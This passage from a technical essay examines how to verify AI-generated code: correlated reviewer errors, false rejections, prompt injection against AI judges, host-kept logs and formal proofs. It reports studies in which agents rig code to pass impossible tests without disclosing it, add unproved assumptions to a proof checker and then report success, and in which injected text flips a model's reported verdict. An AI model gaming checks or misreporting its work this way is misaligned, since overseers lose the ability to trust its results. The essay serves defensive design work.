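Hiding the answer also didn't help much. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated or agreed with the error in 79% of cases. Asking a narrower question worked somewhat better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that feature without knowing which answer it favored. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones.

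These were small open-weight models working on images, and they accepted 71% of wrong answers in the main tests, so nobody should apply these rates to a frontier model reading code. But the direction agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for text. A model is worse at judging its own mistakes than its general weakness as a judge would explain.

### A different model or a better one

The natural remedy for weak self-review is to add a model from another company. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the earlier *Cross-Context Review* experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts. One Claude review in a fresh session plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

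The result may reflect the benefit of using a different model, or GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. So the experiment doesn't show whether the company would do better to mix models or to use GPT-5.4 twice.

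There are other reasons for caution. Song excluded one run of 30 Claude reviews because their origin was uncertain, and 14 sessions because the model call failed. The headline figures come from the first of three runs. Across all three, the mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% and the Claude pairs from 30.0% to 42.7%. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but most of the Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and made the mixed pair look better than it was.

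Even at face value, the results show that the two models' misses were far from independent. Two reviewers with the same individual scores but independent misses would together have found about 64% of the errors, instead of 56.7%. Not every second model helped, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored no higher than a fresh Claude session.

Studies disagree about how similar different models' errors are, partly because they count different things. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more similar errors. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

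The two figures are compatible. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice test offers few wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues included the many questions that the other model got right, and counted a match only if that model repeated the error in every sample. Their method is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is how many of the generator's errors the verifier will share. But Tan and colleagues used models that are now old, and if more accurate models do make more similar errors, their low figure from 2025 may no longer hold.

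The evidence supports verifying with a different model rather than a second session of the same one, provided the different model is at least as capable. But it doesn't justify assuming that the two models fail independently.

### Reviewers that reject correct work

A verifier can also fail by rejecting correct work, and efforts to catch more defects often make this worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs with their requirements and asked whether the code met them. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs on one benchmark. When it also had to explain any rejection and fix the code, it rejected 73.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26.2% and 62.3% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark and the prompt.

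The stricter prompt, which asked for an explanation and a fix, cut the share of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted on that benchmark from 2.4% to zero. It made the model more likely to reject any program, correct or faulty, but no better at telling the two apart.

When the models rejected correct code, they mostly gave substantive reasons. Nearly half of the reasons were supposed flaws in the program's logic, often without an example that could prove them, and another 14% were based on requirements that the models had made up. Jin and Chen therefore suggest testing the reviewer's claim by running the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix on the same tests to see whether the fix changes anything that matters. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well reject correct code less often. Still, a team should measure false rejections alongside false acceptances, because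 a change to the prompt can improve one rate while worsening the other.

False rejections increase with each added verifier. If two reviewers each reject 26% of correct artifacts and both must approve, the pair rejects between 26% and 52%, and about 45% if their false alarms are independent. Independence helps reviewers catch more defects between them, but it also makes them reject more correct artifacts than they would if their false alarms coincided.

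### Measuring the overlap on one's own work

Published rates of joint failure come from other people's models and tasks, so a team needs to measure its own. It should draw a random sample of artifacts, including some that the verifier rejected, and check them for errors against an anchor such as the contract, not against the AI's own tests. The team can't rely on the errors the verifier has caught, because these exclude the ones it accepted.

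For each wrong artifact, the team records whether the verifier accepted it and what kind of task it was. This gives the false acceptance rate on real errors. In the example, a sample of 640 artifacts would contain about 50 errors. If the verifier had accepted 27 of them, the estimate would be 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 67%. The interval is wide but clearly excludes the 11.5% from the trial with planted defects. (Planted defects still have a use, in testing whether a gate works at all.)

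Checking 640 artifacts by hand takes a lot of work. A team that knows which tasks its generator often gets wrong can check fewer artifacts by sampling those tasks more heavily. In the example, 100 open requests would yield about 60 errors. The team then has to weight the results by how common each kind of task is, or it will exaggerate the overall escape rate.

A formula that Nogueira and colleagues used for programs that fail the same tests can also compare two reviewers. If one reviewer misses *F*₁ of *T* defects and the other misses *F*₂, and they miss defects independently, the expected number that both miss is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. Suppose that out of 200 real defects one reviewer misses 60 and the other misses 50. The expected number of shared misses is then 15, give or take about three. If the team counts 40, their misses overlap heavily, and the second reviewer catches only 20 of the 60 defects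 that the first missed.

The formula treats all defects as equally hard, so the excess may come from shared difficulty, shared training or a shared source. To find out which, the team can repeat the calculation for each kind of task. In the refund company's case, the excess would largely disappear once the team separated open requests from complete ones, and the remedy would be to settle the open points before the generator starts. If the excess remains within each kind of task, the reviewers probably share a more specific weakness, and it makes sense to try another model or give one of them a different source.

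A team can also audit a random sample of accepted work, but it takes a large sample to show that defects are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure before one can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands. By the same arithmetic, 100 audits that find no defects are still compatible with an error rate of 3% or more among accepted artifacts.

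These measurements are valid only for the models and tasks in the sample. An upgrade may change which errors the generator makes and which ones the verifier detects. A better generator can even raise the false acceptance rate if its remaining errors are the ones the verifier misses.

### When a second model is worth its cost

A second reviewer's value is the number of defects it catches that the first one missed, and its average score is a poor guide to that number. In the example, the original verifier misses 43 defects per 1,000 tasks. Running it again catches at most 13 or 14 of them, while the other verifier, which looked no better in the trial, catches nearly 39.

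The benefit of catching more defects has to be weighed against the price of the reviews and the time people spend on false alarms. Suppose that each option rejects another 10% of the correct artifacts, about 92 per 1,000 tasks, and that a person needs half an hour to clear each one. Either option would then take 46 hours of people's time, which is 1.2 hours for each defect that the different verifier catches and 3.4 hours for each one that the second run catches. Both options are probably worth it if an escaped defect can expose customers' data, but perhaps neither is if it leads only to a customer refund and an apology.

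Before using two reviewers, however, a team should test the better one alone. Used alone, the different verifier lets 8 defects per 1,000 tasks escape. Adding the original verifier back catches about 4 more, and each takes 12 hours if that verifier rejects correct work at the same rate. Nogueira and colleagues drew the same lesson from their contest problems, where the best single model beat every combination. The comparison with the better reviewer alone is the one people most often leave out when they recommend a second model, since almost any added reviewer finds something.

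A second model makes most sense when it is about as capable as the first, comes from a different family, and has caught different errors on the team's own tasks, and least sense when both models lack the same fact, such as the refund rule in the contract.

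## Controlling what the verifier reads

A verifier from another model family can still accept a wrong artifact because of something it read. An automated test only compares the refund with €20, so no comment in the code can change its result. An AI reviewer has to read the code, the comments and the description of the change, all written by the generator. The reviewer may also read bug reports, web pages or documentation from people outside the company. It receives both this material and its instructions as text, and models do not reliably tell the two apart.

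*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction when it should treat the text as data. For example, an outsider could put such text in a bug report to make the reviewer approve a change it would otherwise reject. Unlike the errors that models share on hard tasks, errors caused by prompt injection can also occur on easy ones.

Text can also mislead a verifier without giving it any instruction. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning in 800 records of web tasks, leaving the actions unchanged. The rate at which AI judges accepted failed tasks rose by up to 90%.

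### Who can write each input

A verifier's inputs fall into four classes. The *host* in the table is the software that runs the pipeline, which the generator cannot change.

| Class of input | Examples from the refund review | Who can write it | How the verifier should treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The contract clause, the review instructions | The people who own the contract and the pipeline | As the standard |
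| Evidence gathered by the host | The result of the employee's test, the list of changed files | The host | As a record of what happened |
| Material written by the generator | The code and its comments, the plan, the description of the change | The generator | As work to judge and claims to check |
| Third-party content | A customer's bug report, another company's documentation | Anybody outside the pipeline | As data that may be false or hostile |

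The refund specification belongs in the third row despite its name, because the AI wrote it. A single log can contain material from more than one class. If the host records that a command printed "all tests passed", the record shows only that the command printed those words, because the generator may have written the program that printed them.

*ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of AI judges that supervise security agents, also sorts inputs by author. It defines a judge's injection surface as the share of its input that an attacker may control. The operator writes the policy and the user's message. Tool output is untrusted, and the agent's own reasoning may be too. The share is easy to calculate and helps a designer decide what to cut, but it is a poor measure of danger because a single sentence can be enough for an attack.

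To limit this exposure, the designer keeps the criteria separate from everything else, has the host collect the evidence, shows the verifier only what its decision requires, passes on the verdict without rewording it, and tests the whole arrangement with hostile inputs.

### Keeping the criteria apart

An attacker who can change the criteria doesn't need to deceive the verifier. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates written access policies into rules a computer can enforce. Its verifier compares the rules with the original sentences and caught 99.7% of the 918 faults the researchers planted in the rules.

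The researchers then added 24 hostile sentences to the policy text. In 16 cases, the system produced the access grant the attacker wanted. In 19, it produced a well-formed rule that the verifier accepts by design, because the rule matches the text. The verifier had no other source to show that the text was false.

The refund review has the same weakness. If someone without authority changes the clause in the reviewer's copy of the contract, the reviewer will approve €21. Habib and colleagues look for remedies outside the verifier, either controlling who can edit the source or showing an expert each grant next to the sentence it came from. The expert also has to know whether that sentence belongs in the policy.

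The review instructions need the same protection as the contract. In one of the 45 studies surveyed in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), Ding and colleagues made small changes to the wording of an AI judge's scoring guide. The judge's accuracy at recognizing harmless answers fell by up to 28%, while its results on the usual benchmark hardly changed. Independent evaluators rated the altered guides higher than the originals, so reading a guide carefully may not reveal the problem, but comparing it with the approved copy would.

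A generator can also influence the criteria without editing them if the verifier reads the generator's account of its work before deciding what to check. A generator that reports "the provided tests pass" may lead the verifier to check only whether those tests pass. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having one model write the acceptance criteria from the task and a description of the starting state. That model never sees the generator's answer, actions or finished files. Other models then run checks on the finished work.

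This system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of 36 command-line tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. A verifier that used the same model but only scored the agents' transcripts did so on 24. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because a tie for first counts as a success if any tied attempt is correct. It also tests the whole design at once, so the separate criteria may account for only part of the gain.

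### Marking everything else as data

A verifier can't always avoid reading text from the generator or from outsiders, since it may have to judge that text. The usual precaution is to put the criteria in the verifier's instructions and mark everything else as data.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) tested this in a system that protects agents from hostile text in web pages, emails and other tool results. Before the agent acts, the system picks out passages that may have influenced the action, and a verifier decides whether any contain an injected instruction. The verifier receives its rules separately from the passages. It may return only a yes or no, the labels of the hostile passages and a one-sentence reason.

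The researchers then added text aimed at the verifier. With three verifier models, attacks did not become systematically more successful, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the separation, because the verifier received the hostile text as material to audit. But they used one fixed text and did not test a verifier without the separation, so the models might have resisted that text anyway.

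Other results are less reassuring. In experiments by Maloyan and Namiot, which Al Masoud and colleagues review, injections succeeded on average 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each defense used alone let through 32% to 67% of attacks. Committees of seven different models did best, cutting the success rate to between 10% and 19%. These models are old and current ones may resist far better, but the figures are still a reason to treat marking as one precaution among several.

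Marking also does not protect against false statements. Some of the sentences that Habib and colleagues inserted gave the model no instruction and only stated an access rule that did not exist. A verifier that treats such a sentence strictly as data can still believe it. The same is true of a code comment that says the contract treats the cancellation day as unused, which the reviewer cannot reject without the contract.

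### Having the host collect the evidence

An agent's report that its tests pass is an unverified claim, and so is a log the agent can edit. The host can replace both by running the tests itself and keeping its own log. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) studied what a host-kept record adds.

The agents, three of Anthropic's Claude models, worked on short programming problems altered so that no correct solution could pass the visible tests. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. Each agent worked in a sealed container without network access. From outside the container, the host logged every tool call and counted attempts to use the network. After the agent stopped, the host ran the tests on a copy of the agent's files and cryptographically signed the log so that any later change would be detectable.

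| Model | Impossible tasks attempted | Cheats | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 180 | 39 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 180 | 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |

In every case, the agent fitted its code to the impossible test. All the cheating occurred on tasks where one expected answer was wrong. No model passed the other half of the tasks, whose tests contradicted each other.

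Ghosh tested two ways of catching the cheats on these 46 and on nine more by agents that knew an AI would review their work. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the full record and caught all 55. Fixed rules applied to the same record caught 27. The rules looked for signs such as changed test files or test values copied into the code, and missed special cases written in other ways. Each method also flagged five of 202 honest passes, mostly for something real, such as a forbidden attempt to use the network.

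Ghosh had expected the opposite, that the rules would catch cheats the judge missed. The judge also caught all 140 cheats, many of them disguised, in a further set of scripted runs.

The judge also caught all 55 cheats when it read only the agent's final report, so the protected record does not explain the judge's success. The report was enough because every agent that Ghosh asked for one admitted what it had done. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking for a final report takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it works only as long as agents answer honestly.

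The record was useful for detecting events that left no other trace. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test and then restored it, so the final files looked untouched. In another run, only the host's counter showed an attempt to use the network. In five runs, Sonnet wrote a report claiming success before it had run any tests, and corrected the report later.

In a demonstration of what can happen when an agent can edit the evidence, a script broke a rule and then rewrote its own transcript. A simple keyword program, standing in for an AI judge, missed the violation in the agent's copy of the transcript but found it in the host's copy. A signature protects the host's copy from later changes, and the signed log failed verification after Ghosh deleted entries from it. The real Sonnet never changed its transcript in 40 runs with an editable copy, so the demonstration shows a possible failure, not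 a common one.

Ghosh also found that adding one sentence to the agent's instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no notice, eight times when told that an AI would review the transcript, and six times when told that a person would review it or only that the session was recorded. It cheated once when told not to write special cases for tests. In a later run, Ghosh gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet still cheated four times, but never used that tool to do so.

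These were single-function tasks, all the agents came from one company, and the judge belonged to the same model family. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record but can't be replaced by it. The evidence supports both conclusions, although support for the first comes mainly from the rare events and the demonstration. For the refund, the host should run the employee's test and give the result directly to the reviewer, whatever the agent reports about it.

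### Showing the verifier only what it needs

Every extra document the verifier reads could contain hostile or misleading text, which is a reason to give it as little as possible. But the verifier needs the source to detect an answer that contradicts it.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to a price range in the first passage.

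Across a larger set of claims, access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faulty and correct items, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source, and the worst scored 0.775 with it, although their prices differed at least tenfold.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors that it found with the full text. Adding ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document was worse, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

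Even correct material can make a verifier's judgments worse. For news summaries, showing the judge a good reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because the judge treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference helped for questions with a single right answer. A reviewer of the refund code should therefore see the expected €20 and the contract clause, but a reference implementation of the refund function would be of little use.

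False complaints can also damage the work if the generator acts on them. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that couldn't see the requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When they instead told the model to revise its answer without giving it a report, the share rose to 87%.

When the evidence is long, the verifier can look up what it needs. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built SAURON, a verifier for agents that handle tasks such as auditing a user's subscriptions. One model sends short queries to the log of the agent's actions and the final state of the user's data, then proposes claims about what it finds. A program checks exact claims, such as one about a stored amount, against the source. A second model checks claims that need interpretation. It sees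 only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it.

On 2,586 human-labeled criteria, SAURON scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct. A judge that used the same model but read only the agent's response scored 0.65. Access to the log mattered most. Without it, SAURON's F1 fell by 0.15 on a smaller test set. Giving it the whole log at once, instead of through short queries, raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost. The short queries therefore did not improve accuracy, and the argument for them is that they save money and expose SAURON to less untrusted text.

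A verifier can answer a narrow question from very little information. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents exaggerate how much of a set of files they have reviewed. Its judge receives the agent's final reply and report, and a measured list of the files whose contents reached the agent. The judge doesn't see the agent's transcript or working folder.

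A code reviewer can't be this selective, because it has to read the code. The host can still leave out the plan and the description of the change, and it can remove comments before at least one of the reviews. That reviewer then loses the comments that explain why unusual code is correct, and the names and messages that remain in the code can also contain misleading text.

### Passing the verdict on without rewording

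A correct verdict can still be misreported to the person who acts on it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied systems in which a solver, a program that decides logical questions, passes its result to an AI model that writes the answer for the user. They independently confirmed each of the solver's verdicts, so any wrong answer came from the AI model.

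Five open models almost always reported the verdict correctly under normal conditions. When hostile text appeared in the formula or in a note beside it, they told the user the opposite in 61% of trials. A warning in the models' instructions cut this to 14%. The researchers then wrote two new texts with the warning in mind, and these succeeded in 43% and 22% of trials.

In more than half of the failures, with or without the warning, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compared only the repeated verdict with the original would have missed all of these. The models had at most 20 billion parameters, so the rates may be much lower for frontier models.

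A program can compute the user's answer from the verdict, so the remedy doesn't depend on the model. Huang and Deng prove that this eliminates the error if the formula represents the question correctly and the solver is right. A model may still write an explanation, but nothing should act on it. In the refund pipeline, the program that runs the employee's test should send its "fail" straight to the gate, which blocks a change until the check succeeds. If an agent summarizes the test results and the gate reads the summary, whether the refund code goes live depends on the agent's wording.

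When the verifier is itself a model, there is no separate solver, but a program can still combine its findings. In Sun and colleagues' system, models propose checks, run them and assess the evidence, while a fixed program determines the verdict, so no model can award a pass. A check that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass, and if the only evidence is the log of the agent's actions, the result stays unverified. Similarly, SAURON marks a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out before it reaches a decision. Such rules reject some good work, but they prevent an attacker from gaining approval by making a check crash.

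The program can only combine the models' outputs, so it will compute a wrong verdict if a model overlooks a requirement or misjudges the evidence.

### Testing with hostile inputs

To test whether its verifier resists manipulation, a team has to add hostile text to the artifacts the verifier reviews, because ordinary artifacts contain none. The team has to do this in a test environment from which nothing can reach customers.

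The tests should begin with artifacts that the verifier rejects. For example, the team could take the code that refunds €21, confirm that the reviewer with the contract rejects it, add hostile text wherever the generator or an outsider can write, and record how often the rejection turns into an approval. Some verdicts change because the input is longer or different, so another copy should contain a similar amount of harmless text for comparison. The tests should also include correct artifacts, since an attacker may want to block good work.

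The scoring could follow Sanayei and colleagues, who made 637 pairs of agent records, each with one faulty and one clean version. They scored each verifier by subtracting the percentage of clean versions it flagged from the percentage of faulty versions it flagged. SAURON flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones, for a score of 95 points. The judge that read only the agent's response flagged 51% of the faulty versions and 68% of the clean ones, so its score was below zero.

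The choice of hostile text strongly affects the result. In Huang and Deng's experiment, Qwen 2.5 14B resisted one kind of text in all 24 trials but failed to resist another in 58% of trials. A team that tested only the first kind would have thought the model was safe. An attacker will use whatever works best, so the team should report the worst result for each input along with the average. Someone who knows the defenses should write part of the test material, because the warning lost much of its benefit when the attack took it into account.

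As with audits of accepted work, a team needs many clean results to show that failures are rare. It can put an attack's success rate below 1% only after about 300 attempts without a success. A new prompt or model calls for a new test. In a study by Li and colleagues that Al Masoud and colleagues review, the choice of prompt template alone changed a judge's resistance by up to 40 percentage points.

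One test should change only the verifier's criteria. The team alters the cancellation clause in the reviewer's copy of the contract and checks whether anything stops the €21 refund. The reviewer should approve the refund, since the code now matches the altered clause. A comparison with the approved contract, or a person who knows what the contract says, has to catch the change.

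## Using formal specifications and proof checkers as the anchor

A proof checker reads a mathematical statement and a proof, and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't interpret prose, so hostile comments and confident reports can't affect its result. A company can therefore let an AI system write both a program and the proof that the program is correct, without trusting either.

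A person first approves a formal specification, the requirement stated in mathematical language. The AI then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. If any step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, partly because a small checker rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them.

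The checker has to confirm both that the proof is valid and that it proves the approved statement. An AI that can edit the statement could replace a hard theorem with an easy one and prove that instead. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers to Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, not to trust an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The blogger's template keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses two more tools to check the proofs against them.

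### Why checking a proof needs no search

Many verification tools look for a counterexample, an input on which the program violates its specification. They pass the search to a solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the solver finds a counterexample, anyone can run the program on it and see the failure. The program passes if the solver reports that no counterexample exists, but that result comes with no input anyone could run to check it.

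The remedy in Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) is to accept such an answer only with a certificate, a written proof that a separate program can check. Philipp illustrates the idea with four conditions, called clauses, on *x* and *y*, each of which is either true or false:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four. The certificate shows this in two steps, each with a hint that lists which clauses to use and in what order.

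| Step | What it adds | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* | 1, 2 | Suppose *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So *x* must be true. |
| 6 | A contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | Step 5 makes *x* true. Clause 3 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

Two variables have only four combinations to try, but 100 variables have more than 10³⁰, so a solver needs elaborate search methods and a lot of code. The checker never searches, because the hints always give the next clause. It only confirms that the clause leaves one possibility open, or none. A program this simple can be small enough for people to prove it correct. Certificates can be very long (Philipp's largest was 4.6 GB), which makes checking slower but doesn't require more trust.

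The checker rejects a false certificate under the same rules. Without clause 4, the other three clauses all hold when *x* and *y* are true, so no certificate could pass. Step 5 of this one would still be valid, but at step 6 the checker would set both variables to true, find no contradiction and reject the step.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle use richer rules that can express most of mathematics. Here too, finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a small kernel checks each step mechanically.

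### A proof that the refund never exceeds the price

Suppose the refund company asks for a proof that no customer gets back more than the price. The AI's code pays *p*(*n* − *d* + 1)/*n*, where *p* is the price, *n* the number of days and *d* the day of cancellation. The price isn't negative, and *d* lies between 1 and *n*. Because *d* is at least 1, *n* − *d* + 1 is at most *n*. The fraction is therefore at most 1, and the refund is at most *p*.

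The proof is correct, and it covers every price, subscription length and day, which no set of tests could do. But the code still pays €21 instead of €20. Both amounts are below €30, and the theorem holds for the contract's formula as well as for the code, so proving it doesn't show that the code follows the contract.

The employee who knows the contract could require the refund to equal *p*(*n* − *d*)/*n*. The AI would have to prove that its formula always gives the same amount, but the two amounts match only when the price is zero. A solver could find a counterexample, such as day 10. This check works only if the requirement comes from the contract rather than the AI's plan.

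A partial specification can also catch the error if it covers a case in which the right and wrong programs differ. For example, it could state the contract's rule that a customer who cancels on the last day has used every day and gets nothing back. The AI's formula refunds €1 on that day, so the proof fails. The employee can check this requirement against the contract without any algebra.

The proof above is also about the formula, which a program may not compute exactly. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which limits them to 2,147,483,647. If a customer cancels a €60,000 yearly subscription on the first day, the code has to multiply 6,000,000 cents by 365. The result, 2,190,000,000, exceeds the limit, so the program may crash or pay a wrong amount even though the theorem is true. To rule this out, the proof has to cover the program's actual arithmetic.

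### What the agents proved and what they assumed

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had already tried the method on a large scale. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), published in July, describes encryption and communication software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove turns each program and its specification into *proof obligations*, statements that must all be true, and solvers try to prove them. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proofs.

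GNATprove confirmed 49,280 obligations, of which 5,039 belonged to a hash map (a data structure for looking up values) whose code and specification a person had written. The total is a poor measure of what the proofs guarantee, because they differ in strength. For the hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange method, the proofs show that the code computes the intended function. For all the post-quantum encryption schemes and communication protocols, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as numbers that exceed their limit or reads outside the permitted memory. In the refund example, this weaker guarantee would rule out the 32-bit error but still allow €21.

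Three modules (the post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM and a prototype of the remote-login protocol SSH) together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp estimates from FrodoKEM alone that this kind of work needs 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable implementation and proof, while supervising the agent took about six hours. That is a factor of 40, which Philipp lowers to 20 to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the agent's instructions.

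Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it counts only hours. The agent also copied much of the FrodoKEM code for each variant instead of sharing it, which will make the code harder to maintain. The saving is probably large, but one developer and one module are too small a sample to establish its size.

The trial also showed how an agent can get around a strong checker. In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it used a command that makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and then reported success. An agent working on the refund could do the same by assuming that its result equals the contract's formula. The proof would then succeed even though the code still pays €21.

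A human reviewer noticed the assumptions, and Philipp changed the agent's instructions to forbid them. The agent then began excluding parts of the code from proof. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions, because GNATprove can't analyze some of the code, such as the part that handles network connections. A count of proved obligations is therefore little use without a list of everything the agent assumed or left out.

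### Two defects that passed every proof

The finished modules also contained errors that no obligation covered. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, which pack different numbers of bits into each coefficient of an encoded message. The agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. Every obligation passed, and so did the published test examples for the smallest size, but the examples for the larger sizes exposed the error.

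In the SSH module, the agent put two inputs in the wrong order. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values, which are a shared secret *K*, a hash *H* of the key exchange, a letter *X* that identifies the key, and a session number:

- The standard requires HASH(*K*, *H*, *X*, session).
- The agent wrote HASH(*K*, *X*, *H*, session).

When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the opening handshake worked because it depends on *H* but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted message then failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and exchanged messages without error.

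The FrodoKEM proof covered only run-time errors and did not specify what the encoder should output, though Philipp presents the encoder as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification. Similarly, the SSH proof did not specify the order of the inputs. Both resemble the proof that the refund never exceeds the price, which was correct but did not address the error. The remedy is to state more of the standard formally, at the risk of stating it wrongly.

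### Correct proofs of wrong specifications

A wrong specification is hard to notice once a checker has accepted the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of the company Runtime Verification, describes a test in which researchers asked an AI model to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

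The same could happen to the refund if the specification applied only to cancellations before day 1. No such cancellation exists, so a program could pay any amount and still meet the specification. One defense is to make the AI show that a real case, such as the cancellation on day 10, satisfies all the assumptions. This catches specifications that apply to no real case, but not the plan's wrong formula, which applies to day 10 and gives €21.

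Such errors are common enough to matter. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent produced Lean statements that compiled for 89.5% of graduate-level problems, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, on specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. These results are a strong reason not to let one model write a specification and another approve it, although both may help a person find mistakes.

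Tolmach and Klaus also warn that a proof may apply to a model of the program instead of the program itself. When researchers asked Claude to describe an existing implementation of Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with the code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus therefore prefer to translate code mechanically, using precisely defined rules, because fixing an error in one rule corrects the translation of every program.

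### Removing the solver from the trusted base

Even a good specification doesn't help if the tools that check programs against it are wrong. Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, translates each program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3. It accepts the program if z3 reports that no counterexample exists for any query. The user therefore has to trust all of z3, a large program in which researchers have found dozens of errors of the kind that could make a false claim pass.

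Philipp's November paper, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system that trusts neither the solvers nor the AI agents. The agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed either. A person reviewed each specification for its meaning, while other agents looked for counterexamples. The specification was then frozen. An agent that considers a frozen specification unworkable may report the problem with evidence, but it may not edit the file. (Philipp's planted defects exposed gaps in this protection, which the project then fixed.)

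For most certificate formats, the system has two checkers. The proof assistant Isabelle generates one from a proof of its correctness. The other is a faster Rust program, verified with Verus. Different agents wrote the two checkers, and different tools check their proofs, so a single error is less likely to affect both. The checker for queries about fixed-width numbers and floating-point arithmetic exists only in the Isabelle version.

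Verus relies on z3, the solver that the checker is supposed to replace, so using Verus to verify the checker seems circular. Philipp avoids this by also certifying the answers z3 gave during that verification. The Isabelle checkers confirm those answers without running Verus, so the chain of trust ends at Isabelle's kernel.

The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the remaining 16 went to the single checker. Seventeen packages were examples from Philipp's own projects, and the other three were the checkers themselves. The result shows the method works on the code it was built for, and Philipp does not present it as an estimate for Rust programs in general. Certification took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification.

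#### What remains trusted

Each result comes with a list of what the user still has to trust:

- the specifications;
- Isabelle's kernel and the compilers;
- the front end of Verus, which translates Rust into an intermediate language;
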